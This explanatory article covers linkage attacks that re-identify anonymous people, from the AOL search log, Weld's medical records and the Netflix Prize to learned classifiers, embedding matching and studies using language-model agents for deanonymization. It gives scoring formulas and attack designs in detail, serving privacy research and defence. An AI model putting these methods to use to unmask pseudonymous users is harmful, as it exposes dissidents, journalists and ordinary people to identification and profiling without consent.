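# Learned linkage attacks: how models re-identify anonymous users from their behaviour, and whether obfuscation stops them

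## What is a linkage attack, and what does the attacker need?

In a linkage attack, someone works out that two sets of records, at least one of them nameless, come from the same person. The records can be hospital visits, film ratings, forum posts, source code or web searches. If one set is tied to a known identity or account, a successful link re-identifies the person behind the other. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, trace the idea to work from 1959 on matching records of births, marriages and deaths by machine. Databases at that time held mostly demographic facts. Companies now keep long logs of what people do, and software can learn a person's habits from one log and look for them in another.

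The best-known case involved no machine learning. On 3 August 2006 the internet company America Online (AOL) posted a file of its customers' web searches for researchers to study. According to the accompanying note, AOL's *500k User Session Collection* (2006), the file contained 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 users between 1 March and 31 May 2006. Each line held the text of a query, the time and, if the user clicked on a result, the rank of that result and the site's domain. AOL had replaced usernames and network addresses with a number for each user. Ohm (2010) explains in *Broken Promises of Privacy* that the file was of little use to researchers unless they could see which searches came from the same person.

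A few bloggers argued that the release violated nobody's privacy, since nobody had tied a number to a person. Then two New York Times reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, went through the searches of user 4417749. The user had searched for "numb fingers", "60 single men", landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a subdivision of Gwinnett County. The reporters soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL fired the researcher who had released the file and his supervisor, and its chief technology officer resigned.

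AOL's apology, printed in ClickZ's *User Search Data*, conceded that queries "can sometimes include" identifying information. That is true, but much of the harm came from the number that linked each user's queries. Anyone could have searched for "numb fingers", but once that search is listed under the same number as the Lilburn searches, it reveals something about Thelma Arnold's health. Ohm distinguishes information that can hurt a person from information that can identify her, and the two often appear in different lines of the same log. Deleting only the embarrassing queries would therefore leave identifying ones, such as the search for landscapers.

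### Why removing names fails

Arnold's searches contained unusually many clues, but three ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees, without names, addresses or social security numbers but with ZIP code (the American postcode), birth date and sex. Governor William Weld assured the public that their privacy was safe. Latanya Sweeney, then a computer science graduate student, bought the voter roll of Weld's home city, Cambridge, for twenty dollars. According to Ohm, six people in Cambridge shared the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney identified Weld's medical records and sent them to his office.

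A ZIP code, birth date or sex doesn't single anybody out alone, but together they do, because there are far more combinations than people. The United States had 29,343 ZIP codes in 1990, and a century has about 36,500 birth dates. With two sexes, that gives about 2.1 billion combinations for 248 million people. Narayanan and Shmatikov measure identifying information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits a group in half. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out one person among everyone alive, since 33 halvings reduce eight billion people to one.

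*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated that 87% of Americans, or 216 million of the 248 million people in the 1990 census, could be uniquely identified, like Weld, by ZIP code, birth date and sex. That figure is still widely cited, but it is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) estimated 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000.

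Golle lacked the details of the earlier method needed to explain the gap, but guessed that the way the 1990 census grouped ages by ZIP code might be part of it. The counting rule in Sweeney's paper may be another cause. For each ZIP code, she took an age band, say 19 to 24, and worked out how many combinations of sex and birth date it allows (2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380). If the residents in that band did not outnumber the combinations, she counted all of them as likely unique. But birthdays are not evenly spread, so some of those residents can share a sex and birth date. By Golle's formula, if n people of one sex in one ZIP code were born in the same year, the expected number whose birthday no one else in the group shares is n × (364/365)^(n−1). For n = 365, that comes to about 134 people, or 37%, whereas Sweeney's rule would count all 365.

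People are also harder to single out if they belong to a large age group or live in a populous ZIP code. American Scientist (2014) also got 87% for an imaginary country in which every ZIP code holds 5,000 men and 5,000 women with random birth dates, but real populations are less evenly spread. Golle calculated that a man filling in a form that asks for his age and ZIP code would be hardest to identify if he claimed to be 21 and living at Camp Pendleton, California, because he would share those answers with 4,099 others.

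The corrected figure is still most of the population. Golle's paper may be more useful for showing what happens when the data holder makes one field less precise. When the table gives only the year of birth instead of the full date, the share of unique people drops from 63% to 0.2%, so this kind of trimming works very well for a table with three columns.

Coarsening a few fields stops working when a dataset records many details about each person. A model that Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye described in Scientific American's *“Anonymous” Data Won’t Protect Your Identity* gives a 99.98% chance of re-identifying an American from 15 characteristics, and behavioural logs contain far more than 15. Narayanan and Shmatikov, who had earlier re-identified Netflix customers from their film ratings, argue that coarsening breaks down once a dataset holds hundreds or thousands of observations per person. Three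 months of searches can't be coarsened like a birth date without making the search log useless for research.

### What the attacker needs, and who has it

The attacker needs a history (records he already knows belong to a given user), nameless records that might belong to the same user, and a way to compare the two. In the Weld case, the history was the voter roll, the nameless records were the hospital file, and the comparison was an exact match on three shared columns. Behaviour rarely allows an exact match, since people seldom repeat the same searches in the same order from month to month. The attacker instead summarises each user's history in a stored profile and measures how closely the nameless records resemble it.

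A search engine collects all of this through its normal operation. *SimAttack* (2016), a study of tools for private web search, assumes that the attacker is a search engine whose users have only just adopted such a tool. The engine already has a history of every query they made without protection. It therefore has the most data on the heaviest searchers, and installing the tool doesn't delete that data.

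A chatbot provider is in the same position, often with longer and more personal text. In *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian news article on the copyright suit against OpenAI, Сизов (2026) reports the newspapers' allegation that the company built a database of about 78 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations for its own analysis. If so, OpenAI would hold both the anonymised conversations and the account histories.

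Other attackers have to gather the data. A forum reader with no special access can use public posts under a pseudonym as the nameless records and a public professional profile as the history. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to make this kind of match from free text. An employer can compare an anonymous complaint with years of signed e-mail and code from its staff. A state can demand records from companies, as Ohm notes of telephone call logs, and so can combine data that no single company has. Lermen and colleagues name dissidents, journalists and activists among the likely targets.

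Much commercial linking is simpler than this. Narayanan and Shmatikov describe a booming trade in joining different companies' data, mostly through "anonymous identifiers" such as a phone number that each company scrambles in the same way. The same phone number always gives the same code, so the companies can link their records by matching codes.

### Three different questions

An attacker who has the ingredients may want to know any of three things, and a defence against one can be useless against another.

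When the sender of a query is hidden, for example behind a proxy (a server that passes queries on under its own address) or Tor (a chain of relays that does this more thoroughly), the search engine can try to work out who sent it. It receives the words of the query but no account, so it compares the query with the profiles of many users, called the candidate set, and picks one of them or nobody.

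An attacker with a single suspect asks whether a record belongs to that person. For example, an employer may want to know whether a particular engineer wrote a leaked memo. The answer is yes or no, but the employer needs to know how closely a stranger's memo would resemble the engineer's writing by chance, because some resemblance proves very little on its own.

Sometimes the attacker knows who the user is and needs to work out which of her records are real and which are noise. For example, a user may search from her own account while software on her computer sends fake queries to hide the real ones, and the search engine tries to tell them apart. *SimAttack* treats this problem separately from that of identifying a hidden sender. It then considers users who combine both defences, so that the attacker has to identify the person and the real query together.

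An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random guess would succeed, which varies across these tasks. With 1,000 equally active candidates, a random guess at who sent a query is right once in a thousand. With one real query among seven fakes, a random guess at which one is real is right once in eight. A 40% success rate is therefore 400 times the rate of random guessing in the first case, but only about three times in the second.

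### Closed worlds, open worlds, precision and recall

According to Lermen and colleagues, a link is harder to find when there are more candidates and when the true owner is less likely to be among them. In a closed world, the owner is always among the candidates. In an open world, the owner may be missing, and the attacker then does best to name nobody. Most real situations are open. For example, AOL's search network had 42.7 million visitors in May 2006, according to the company's statement in ClickZ, but the file it released covered about 657,000 users. A given AOL customer therefore had roughly a 1 in 65 chance of being in the file.

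Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of the identifiable records that he identifies correctly. Suppose he has 1,000 anonymous search logs, and the owner of every one is in his candidate set. He names an owner for 500 logs, makes no guess for the other 500, and gets 450 right. His precision is 90% and his recall is 45%. If the data also includes 9,000 logs from people outside the candidate set, and he wrongly names an owner for 2% of them, he makes another 180 false identifications. His recall is still 45%, but his precision falls to 450 out of 680, or 66%.

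Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. Write π for the share of nameless records whose owner is in the candidate set, T for recall, W for the share of those records that the attacker pins on the wrong person, and F for the share of ownerless records to which he attaches any name at all. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

In the example, π is 0.1, T is 0.45, W is 0.05 and F is 0.02. As π shrinks, F has more effect on precision, and a closed-world test does not measure F. An attacker can keep precision high by naming a user only when very confident, but this lowers recall. Users are still at risk, because an attack that names only one in twenty of them and is nearly always right gives the attacker a short list to act on.

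Sweeney's team has tested her three facts on real people. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that the team looked at 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had shared their DNA data without their names. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, the team put names to 241 of these (42%), and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, allowing for nicknames. Precision was therefore 97%, and recall was about 40% of the 579. Some of the volunteers presumably appear on no public list, and leaving them out would raise the recall. They also help explain why 42% is lower than Golle's 63%, because even if no one else in the country shares a person's ZIP code, birth date and sex, an attacker can't identify her this way without a named list that includes her.

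### Linking a person is not the same as describing one

A model can also guess a person's age, city, income or health from what she writes or buys without learning who she is, which is called attribute inference. Narayanan and Shmatikov give the examples of inferring pregnancy from shopping records and personality traits from Facebook likes, and treat this as a separate risk from re-identification. The attacker needs no other history of her, only knowledge of what people of a given age or city tend to write or buy.

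Inferring personal details often leads to a link. The reporters who found Thelma Arnold worked out a town and a probable surname before they looked for a person, and Lermen and colleagues describe re-identification as profiling an anonymous person and then matching the profile to a known identity. But a link does not require a description that a human would recognise. An attacker can sometimes tell that two lists of film ratings belong to the same person because they match so closely, without learning her age or city. Somebody who removes every mention of her home town from her posts makes the town harder to infer, but may not make the posts any harder to link to her.

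## How does a model learn to recognise one person's records?

Comparing one list of film ratings with a million others takes a program, and most such programs follow the same procedure. The attacker collects a history for each candidate and turns every record into features. He then trains a model to tell one person's features from another's, or uses one that someone else has trained. The model scores each anonymous record against the candidates, and the attacker names the best match or declines to name anyone.

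*Where You Are Is Who You Are* (Naini, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with four invented people. A table without names gives the share of a day each person spent in a dormitory, a restaurant and a library, and one row is 75%, 15%, 10%. A table from another day has names, and Jill's row is 70%, 20%, 10%. The absolute differences across the three columns add up to 10 points between the nameless row and Jill's, 84 for John's and 120 for both Mary's and Mike's, so the nameless row is probably Jill's.

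This example needs no training because it has only three features, and each counts equally. Real records have many more, and some are much better clues than others. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012), Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues tried to identify who wrote blog posts from among 100,000 candidates. According to Narayanan's blog post about the study, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), they turned each post into about 1,200 numbers, such as how often the author used uppercase words and how many words appeared exactly once.

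An attacker who uses embeddings doesn't have to choose features by hand. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to re-identify chatbot users from their prompts in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* They used a Google embedding model to turn each conversation into 3,072 numbers. Unlike a count of uppercase words, a single number in an embedding usually has no meaning that a person could name. The median conversations in their two main datasets had only 45 and 58 words, compared with 335 for the 2012 blog posts, so there was little to count. Even so, counts of four-character sequences, used with a trained classifier, did about as well as embeddings on the larger dataset.

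### Four designs

The most direct design is a separate classifier for each user, a model that sorts records into hers and not hers. The attacker trains it on her past records and a sample of other people's. A simple version, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model scores one of her records too low or someone else's too high. If she hardly ever writes in capitals, the weight on uppercase words becomes negative.

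This design suits an attacker with a single suspect, such as the employer with a leaked memo, because he needs only one classifier. To search 10,000 candidates, he needs 10,000 classifiers and has to run every anonymous record through all of them. Adding a user is easy because the existing classifiers don't need to change, but a user with three known records provides very little training data. The scores are also hard to compare because each classifier is trained separately. A score of 0.8 from Jill's classifier may be weaker evidence of a match than 0.7 from Mary's, so the attacker has to correct for this using records he held back from training.

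The second design is one classifier with a class for each user, trained on everybody's history at once. It computes a total s for every user, as above, and turns the totals into probabilities:

probability of user u = exp(s_u) / (sum of exp(s_v) over all users v)

The model now scores users against each other, so their scores are comparable. This suits an attacker with a fixed list of people and plenty of records for each. However, memory and training time grow quickly with the number of users. With 3,072 features and 10,000 users, the model has about 31 million weights. Doubling the users doubles both the weights and the training records, so a plain training run takes about four times as long. Adding a user requires retraining. Pham and colleagues trained on small batches of records to make thousands of classes manageable. For source code, a common choice is a random forest, which takes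 a vote among many decision trees.

The probabilities always add up to one, even if the record belongs to a stranger, so a stranger's record can get a high score only because one user resembles it more than the others do.

A linkage function learns how much any one person's records tend to differ from each other. The attacker takes pairs of records whose owners he knows and labels each pair "same person" or "different people". He calculates the difference in each feature for every pair and trains a classifier on those differences. The classifier might learn that post length is a poor clue, because most people write both short and long posts, while "colour" in one post and "color" in the other is good evidence of two authors. Given a new pair, it estimates the probability that both records come from one person. Gervais, Shokri and colleagues (2014) applied this approach to web searches in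 *Quantifying Web-Search Privacy*.

The training data doesn't have to include the target, which is a great advantage. An attacker could train the function on thousands of bloggers and then use it on a suspect who has left only two e-mails. New users don't require retraining either. However, the number of pairs grows quickly. A thousand users with 20 records each give 190,000 "same person" pairs and almost 200 million "different people" pairs. The attacker will normally train on a small sample of the "different people" pairs, which makes the function predict too many matches until he corrects for it. And since the function uses the same weights for everyone, it may miss personal quirks. If semicolons are a poor clue for most writers, the function will give them little weight even for the one writer who puts them in every sentence, whereas a classifier trained to recognise her would pick up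 the habit.

Nearest neighbour on embeddings requires no training by the attacker. He uses a company's existing general-purpose embedding model to compute an embedding of every known record, and stores each one with its owner. When an anonymous record arrives, he computes its embedding, finds the closest stored one and attributes the new record to that embedding's owner. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The method works even with only one known record for a user, and adding a user only requires storing more embeddings. Embeddings of the roughly 176,000 conversations in the two datasets that Pham and colleagues used would take up about two gigabytes at four bytes per number.

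General-purpose embeddings put texts with similar meanings close together, which doesn't necessarily group one person's texts. Two strangers' questions about the same software bug may end up closer together than one person's questions about the bug and about soup.

Pham and colleagues also tested a compromise. They reduced the influence of the directions in which a single author's conversations tend to vary, an adjustment similar to what a linkage function learns, and then averaged each user's embeddings into one profile. These profiles worked well for software developers, who had an average of 27 conversations each. For general chatbot users, who had seven, nearest neighbour and the classifier with a class per user did better, probably because an average of a few conversations is unreliable. The classifier also linked noticeably more of these users' conversations than the other methods but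 exposed about the same number of people, presumably because most of the extra matches came from people it had already identified.

All four designs can judge each nameless record separately. An attacker with two complete tables of the same people can do better by matching everybody at once. If two nameless rows both look most like Jill, only one can be hers, so the other must belong to someone else. Naini and colleagues tested this on phone records, web browsing histories and GPS tracks, with up to 50,000 users, and found joint matching significantly more accurate than matching people one by one. But joint matching relies on each person having one row in each table, and a wrong match can take the row that belonged to somebody else.

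### Naming someone or nobody

The simplest way for the attacker to abstain is to set a threshold and name the best candidate only if its score is above, say, 0.9. A higher threshold trades recall for precision.

The attacker can also look at the gap between the two highest scores. If they are 0.91 and 0.90, the record resembles both candidates almost equally, and choosing the first is little better than guessing between them. Scores of 0.80 and 0.55 are lower, but the wider gap gives him a better reason to name the first.

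An attacker can make a poor attack useful by abstaining when unsure. Narayanan's blog post reports that the attack in the 2012 study picked the right author from 100,000 about 20% of the time when it had to guess every time. When a confidence score determined whether to guess, precision rose to over 80% while recall only halved. Out of 100 anonymous authors, the attacker would name someone for about 12 and be right for about 10 of those.

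Raising precision by the last few points can greatly reduce the share of people linked. Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles with accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, using a set of about 89,000 candidate accounts. Using embeddings alone, and measuring confidence by the gap between the top two candidates, they linked 26.3% of people at 90% precision but only 4.4% at 99%.

A confidence threshold that works for one model may fail for another. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested language-model agents that search the web to re-identify people from anonymised text and label each guess with a confidence level. For six set-ups, guesses marked "High" were 7 to 22 percentage points less precise than those marked "Very High", so an attacker could reasonably accept both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference was 53 points, and only 44% of its "High" guesses were right.

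Changing an agent's tools can also change how often it is confident and how often its confident guesses are right. Without web search, Kimi K3 gave confident answers in 12.3% of cases, down from 39.4%, but its precision hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4 Flash instead marked a larger share of its guesses as high-confidence, and the precision of its "Very High" guesses fell from 99% to 55%. An attacker who changes the model or its tools therefore has to set the confidence threshold again, using people whose identities are already known.

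### Why a 1% error rate is far too high

Suppose a detector accepts 90% of a person's own records and has a false acceptance rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly accepts 1% of other people's records. This detector looks very good when there is only one suspect.

Now the attacker compares one nameless record with 10,000 candidates, exactly one of whom is the owner. He can expect 0.9 true matches. Each of the other 9,999 candidates has a 1% chance of matching by accident, which gives about 100 false matches. Precision, the share of his matches that are correct, is 0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99), or 0.89%.

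To find the false acceptance rate f that would give 90% precision, solve

0.9 / (0.9 + 9,999 × f) = 0.9

The false matches, 9,999 × f, must equal 0.1, so f is about 0.00001, or one in 100,000. That is a thousandth of the starting rate.

| False acceptance rate per comparison | Expected false matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

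The table optimistically assumes that the detector still catches 90% of true records as the threshold rises. If recall falls to 45%, the false acceptance rate has to be one in 200,000 to keep precision at 90%. Precision also falls in the open world, where the owner may not be among the candidates. If the owner is present in only one search out of ten, a false acceptance rate of one in 100,000 gives a precision of just 47%, even with 90% recall, and the attacker needs a rate of one in a million to get back to 90%. Such low rates are hard to measure, since a detector with a rate of one in 100,000 makes only about ten mistakes in a million comparisons with strangers.

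The attacker can improve his odds by keeping only the best-scoring candidate. This limits him to one false match per search, but he is right only if the true owner outscores everyone who matched by accident.

Pooling records helps much more. Suppose an attacker has three nameless records that he knows come from the same person, as anyone with the AOL file did, and he requires all three to match. If the errors are independent, the detector accepts the true owner 73% of the time (0.9³) and a given stranger one time in a million (0.01³). Precision over 10,000 candidates is then nearly 99%. Real errors are rarely independent, because a stranger who shares the target's job and home town may match on all three records. Still, pooling is why a persistent pseudonym is much more dangerous than a series of unconnected posts.

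Some published false acceptance rates count mistakes per comparison and others count them per search. At one in 100,000 per comparison, a stranger's record compared with 10,000 people has about a 10% chance of matching at least one of them. Pham and colleagues report many of their results at a false acceptance rate of 10%, counting an unknown user as falsely accepted if the attacker attaches any of her conversations to a known user. This is much stricter than a 10% rate per comparison, which would be useless in a search of 10,000 people.

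### Faults that flatter a test

A model learns whatever separates the people in its training data, which may have little to do with the people themselves. If one blogger writes about cooking and another about football, a model can tell them apart by the word "oven", but it will fail when the cook writes anonymously about politics. To prevent this, the 2012 blog study removed signatures, and the only words it used as features were function words, which are small grammatical words such as "since". In a harder test, where the history came from a different blog by the same author, the share of correct first guesses fell from 20% to about 12%. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) likewise found that methods that were very accurate within one medium struggled to link authors across blogs, Twitter and Reddit.

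Whether a model is wrong to learn a user's topics depends on the attack. A search engine can reasonably use a lifelong interest in beekeeping to recognise a user. The mistake is to rely on topics that happen to appear in both the training and the test data but won't last.

If a researcher splits a user's searches at random, one evening's searches for flights to Lisbon can end up in both the training and test data. The model then appears to recognise the person when it has only recognised the trip. Pham and colleagues avoided this by training on earlier conversations and testing on the most recent quarter of their data. The attacks did worse as the gap between training and test data grew, though still much better than random guessing. The mix of known and unknown users also changed, which may explain part of the drop. Lermen and colleagues went further when they split Reddit users' histories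 in two, discarding all comments from a year around the split.

A gap alone doesn't remove every shortcut. Pham and colleagues deleted file paths, web addresses, usernames and repository names from the developers' conversations, because any of these could have identified the owner. In the general chatbot data, they removed conversations that began or ended identically under several identities. Most of these conversations came from bots. Some of this cleaning may make the attack look weaker than it would be in practice, because a real provider would see the file paths unless the user or her proxy removed them.

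The closed-world assumption, that the right person is always among the candidates, may be the easiest fault to overlook because many tests rely on it. Koppel, Schler and Argamon, in *Authorship Attribution*, describe choosing from a small, closed set of authors as the simplest version of the problem and the one that has received the most attention. Researchers also usually assume plenty of text from each candidate. Adding people outside that set makes the test open-world, but the model must not have trained on them, or it may have learned to reject them in particular. In a realistic test, Pham and colleagues found that a longer history sometimes lowered the attacker's success, because it brought in more candidates to confuse with the right one.

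The volunteers or accounts in a test may also be unusually easy to identify. Lermen and colleagues could check their matches between Hacker News and LinkedIn only because the users had publicly linked the two, which suggests that those users weren't trying very hard to stay anonymous. The researchers accept that their recall may be too high for this reason, but argue that the false positive rate should carry over to real attacks, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about ordinary profiles. That is plausible if the model and the size of the candidate set stay the same. With a hundred times as many candidates, each nameless record has a hundred times as many strangers who could match by accident, so the attacker needs a stricter threshold.

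## How were anonymous film raters identified?

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by at least 10%. It gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings made by 480,189 subscribers between December 1999 and December 2005. Each rating was one to five stars and had a date, and Netflix had replaced subscribers' names with numbers. Netflix told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't find themselves in the file, because it held less than a tenth of the full data and Netflix had altered some of it.

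*Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger who knew a few of a subscriber's film ratings could usually find that subscriber's record in an anonymised file. This works because even people who have seen many films have rated only a small part of the catalogue, and rarely the same part as anyone else. Narayanan and Shmatikov measured the overlap between two subscribers as the films both had rated, as a share of the films either had rated. Most subscribers did not overlap by more than half with anyone else in the file.

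### The score

The attacker starts with a few facts about one person, perhaps from a chat over lunch about films. He then scores every record in the file against them, adding up one term for each film i that he knows about:

score = sum of w_i × (e^(−|difference in stars| / 1.5) + e^(−|difference in days| / 30))

w_i = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated film i)

Each exponential measures how closely two values match. An exact match on the stars gives 1, a rating one star out gives 0.51, and a date ten days out gives 0.72. The printed exponents lack minus signs and absolute values, but without them some mismatches would score higher than exact matches. The weight w_i makes rare films count for more. With natural logarithms, it is 0.082 for a film with 200,000 ratings and 0.217 for a film with 100.

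Suppose the attacker knows when a colleague rated two popular films and an obscure horror film, and how many stars she gave each. This invented table shows three records from the file, with each film's points in brackets.

| | Hit 1 (200,000 ratings) | Hit 2 (100,000 ratings) | Horror film (100 ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | 5 stars, 1 March | 4 stars, 10 March | 2 stars, 20 March | |
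| Record A | 4 stars, 11 March (0.10) | 4 stars, 25 March (0.14) | 2 stars, 23 March (0.41) | 0.65 |
| Record B | 5 stars, 1 March (0.16) | 4 stars, 11 March (0.17) | not rated (0) | 0.33 |
| Record C | 5 stars, a year later (0.08) | 3 stars, a year later (0.04) | 4 stars, a year later (0.06) | 0.18 |

Record B matches the colleague almost perfectly on the two hits, but A ranks well ahead of it because of the horror film. C ranks last even though it contains all three films, because its dates are a year off and two of its ratings are wrong.

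The attacker names the top-scoring subscriber only if the gap between the two best scores is at least 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores in the file. If the standard deviation here were 0.05, A would lead by 6.4 standard deviations and he would name A. If he had never heard about the horror film, B would lead A by 0.33 to 0.24. But tens of thousands of other subscribers would have rated both hits, and if one of them scored nearly as high as B, he would correctly name nobody, since B isn't his colleague.

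Narayanan and Shmatikov designed this score by hand, without training a model, and picked the constants 1.5 and 30 because they worked best on the Netflix data. Otherwise the attack has the same parts as the learned attacks that followed: features, weights, a ranking of candidates and a rule for abstaining. A linkage function could have learned how much one person's ratings on two sites tend to differ, which Narayanan and Shmatikov had to assume. In 2026, Lermen and colleagues also studied films, using what people wrote about them on Reddit.

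### How much the attacker has to know

To test the attack, the researchers took some ratings from a random subscriber's record, made them less accurate and tried to use them to find the record.

| What the attacker knows | Subscribers he can single out |
|---|---|
| Eight films, up to two of them completely wrong, with dates up to 14 days out | 99% |
| Two films, with dates up to 3 days out | 68% |
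| Eight films outside the 500 most-rated, up to two of them wrong, with no dates | 84% |

For the 32% whom two films didn't single out, the attacker needed only about three more bits of information, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely records. He would need 19 bits if he knew nothing. Unusual tastes were also common, as 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the top 500.

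The 99% and 68% figures come from the 2008 version of the paper. Some summaries, such as gandrille's notes in *2006 Netflix Prize*, give 96% and 64%, apparently from the 2006 draft.

Because Netflix had published records for only some of its subscribers, the person an attacker was looking for might not be in the file. The researchers therefore ran each search again after deleting that person's record. The attack usually found the record when it was there and reported no match when it had been deleted.

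The percentages somewhat overstate how well a real attacker would do, because the simulated attacker's facts came from the target's own record, with errors that the researchers chose. The test measures how much a person stands out to someone who already knows a few true facts about her, but not how often a stranger could learn those facts.

### The check on real people

For a more realistic test, the researchers used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where many people post under their own names. They tried only a few dozen users because IMDb's terms restricted automated collection. Two of these users strongly matched Netflix records. The best record scored 28 standard deviations above the second best for one user and 15 for the other. The first match came mainly from the ratings and the second mainly from the dates. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than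 two standard deviations.

Nobody confirmed the two matches, since the researchers had no list of who was who. But a lead of 15 or 28 is so far above the threshold of 1.5 that a coincidence is very unlikely. One of the two people had rated *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a film about Noam Chomsky on Netflix, and the researchers inferred his politics from his strong opinions of them. They also wondered whether his dislike of *Super Size Me* was related to his weight, which is a much weaker inference. He lost privacy even without these guesses, because the match revealed all his ratings in the file, including those he had never made public.

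Critics emphasized the small number of matches. ITIF's *Setting the Record Straight* (2014), a think-tank report by Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro, argues that removing identities from data works when the data holder does it properly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Making Perfect De-Identification the Enemy of Good De-Identification* used the report's Netflix example to calculate a re-identification rate of 0.0004%, or two matches among 480,189 subscribers.

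Narayanan and Shmatikov searched the Netflix file for a few dozen IMDb users and found two matches, so the success rate shouldn't be calculated out of the file's 480,189 subscribers. Most of those IMDb users probably weren't in the file. Netflix had published the records of about one subscriber in eight, so even if 40 IMDb users had all been subscribers, only about five would have been there to find. (The true number could be higher, because the file seems to over-represent people with many ratings.) Two matches out of five is a lot, but the sample is far too small to give a rate. Narayanan and Shmatikov called the check a proof of concept that implied nothing about what percentage of IMDb users an attacker could identify.

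### Why noise barely helps

Netflix said it had altered the data, but the researchers found little sign of this. They got the full rating histories of two acquaintances who were in the file. The first had 306 ratings, of which one differed from the published version, and the second had 229, of which five differed. Some of those differences may have come from the subscribers changing their ratings.

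Much heavier noise wouldn't have stopped the attack either, because changing ratings and dates has the same effect as an attacker misremembering them, which the score already allows for. If Netflix had moved every rating by a full star and every date by two weeks, the right record would still have kept 57% of its maximum score. Schneier (2007), in *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't*, concluded that such changes make the problem only slightly harder. Noise also doesn't change which films are listed in a record. Netflix could have published only the popular films, but unpopular films make up most of the entries in a database like this, and contestants needed them.

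A short calculation shows why so few facts are enough. Suppose no other record agrees with the target's on more than one film in ten. If the attacker knows seven of her films, chosen at random, the probability that a given stranger's record matches all seven is at most one in ten million. Among 480,189 records, the chance that any stranger's record matches is below 5%. With ten times as many records, the attacker would need only one more film to keep the chance below 5%.

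Narayanan and Shmatikov proved a general version of this, but for a simpler rule that rejects a record over a single bad mismatch. *Provable De-anonymization of Large Datasets with Sparse Dimensions* (Datta, Sharma and Sinha, 2012) analysed a close variant of the weighted score, which leaves out dates and averages the weighted matches over the films the attacker knows. Let M be the average weight of those films and γ the largest error in any of the attacker's ratings, as a share of the four-star range. The highest possible score is M, which a record gets if it matches everything exactly. The right record loses at most a share γ of each film's weight, so it scores at least (1 − γ)M.

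If a stranger's record scored highest, the right record would rank second or lower. The second-best score would then be at least (1 − γ)M, so the stranger's record could lead by at most γM. A top record that leads by more than γM must therefore be the right one, provided the target is in the file.

Datta and colleagues then counted how many Netflix records meet this condition when three quarters of the known films are rare, meaning fewer than about 20,000 people rated them.

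| Largest error in the attacker's ratings | Ten known films | Twenty known films |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 78% | 96% |
| 15% | 39% | 67% |
| 20% | 11% | 23% |

These shares exclude subscribers who had rated too few films, or too few rare ones, for the test. Those subscribers made up 31% of the file for ten films and 47% for twenty, so with ten films and a 10% error, the guarantee covers about 53% of all subscribers. The guarantee also tolerates less noise than the attack does. One star is 25% of the rating range, so even in the last row, the attacker can't be off by a full star or wrong about two films in eight.

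However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a subscriber who doesn't meet it may still be easy to find. With eight exact ratings and no dates, Datta and colleagues could isolate 72% of all records, compared with 84% for the original hand-tuned attack. They also proved that if most of the films the attacker knows are rare and a record agrees closely with them, its owner usually shares much of the target's taste in other films, even if the match is wrong.

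### Phone calls, browsing and GPS tracks

The Netflix attack relies on two records of the same events, since someone who watches a film may rate it on both sites in the same week. Naini and colleagues, whose joint matching was described earlier, studied a harder problem. They used data from two periods that didn't overlap and discarded all the times, keeping only a histogram of each person's share of activity at each place, so the attacker had to match people by their habits alone.

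To compare two histograms x and y, Naini and colleagues took their average a and calculated

distance = sum of x × log(x/a) + sum of y × log(y/a)

over all places. The distance is 0 if the histograms are identical and reaches its maximum, 2 log 2, if they have no place in common. It measures how much worse a single set of habits explains both histograms than two separate sets would. The attacker then chooses the pairing of all nameless histograms with all named ones that gives the smallest total distance. The researchers had proved this optimal for long records in which each visit is an independent draw from fixed habits. Real visits aren't independent, but the measure still beat three common alternatives on all their data.

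Their largest test used two weeks of calls from April 2012 by 46,986 customers of the phone company Orange in Ivory Coast. The average customer had connected to about seven antennas. The researchers compared the share of each customer's calls at each antenna and correctly matched 9,927 people (21.1%) between the first week and the second. Random pairing would get about one right. With 1,000 customers, they matched 78%.

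They matched 90% of 121 people by the websites each person visited. Most of the sites had only one visitor in the group. They matched more than half of the 102 people who had visited at least one of the five most popular sites, using only the 60 most popular sites. They also matched 58% of 154 people by their GPS tracks from Beijing.

Joint matching worked better when it included more anonymous callers, so a customer's privacy depends partly on how many other people's records the company releases with hers.

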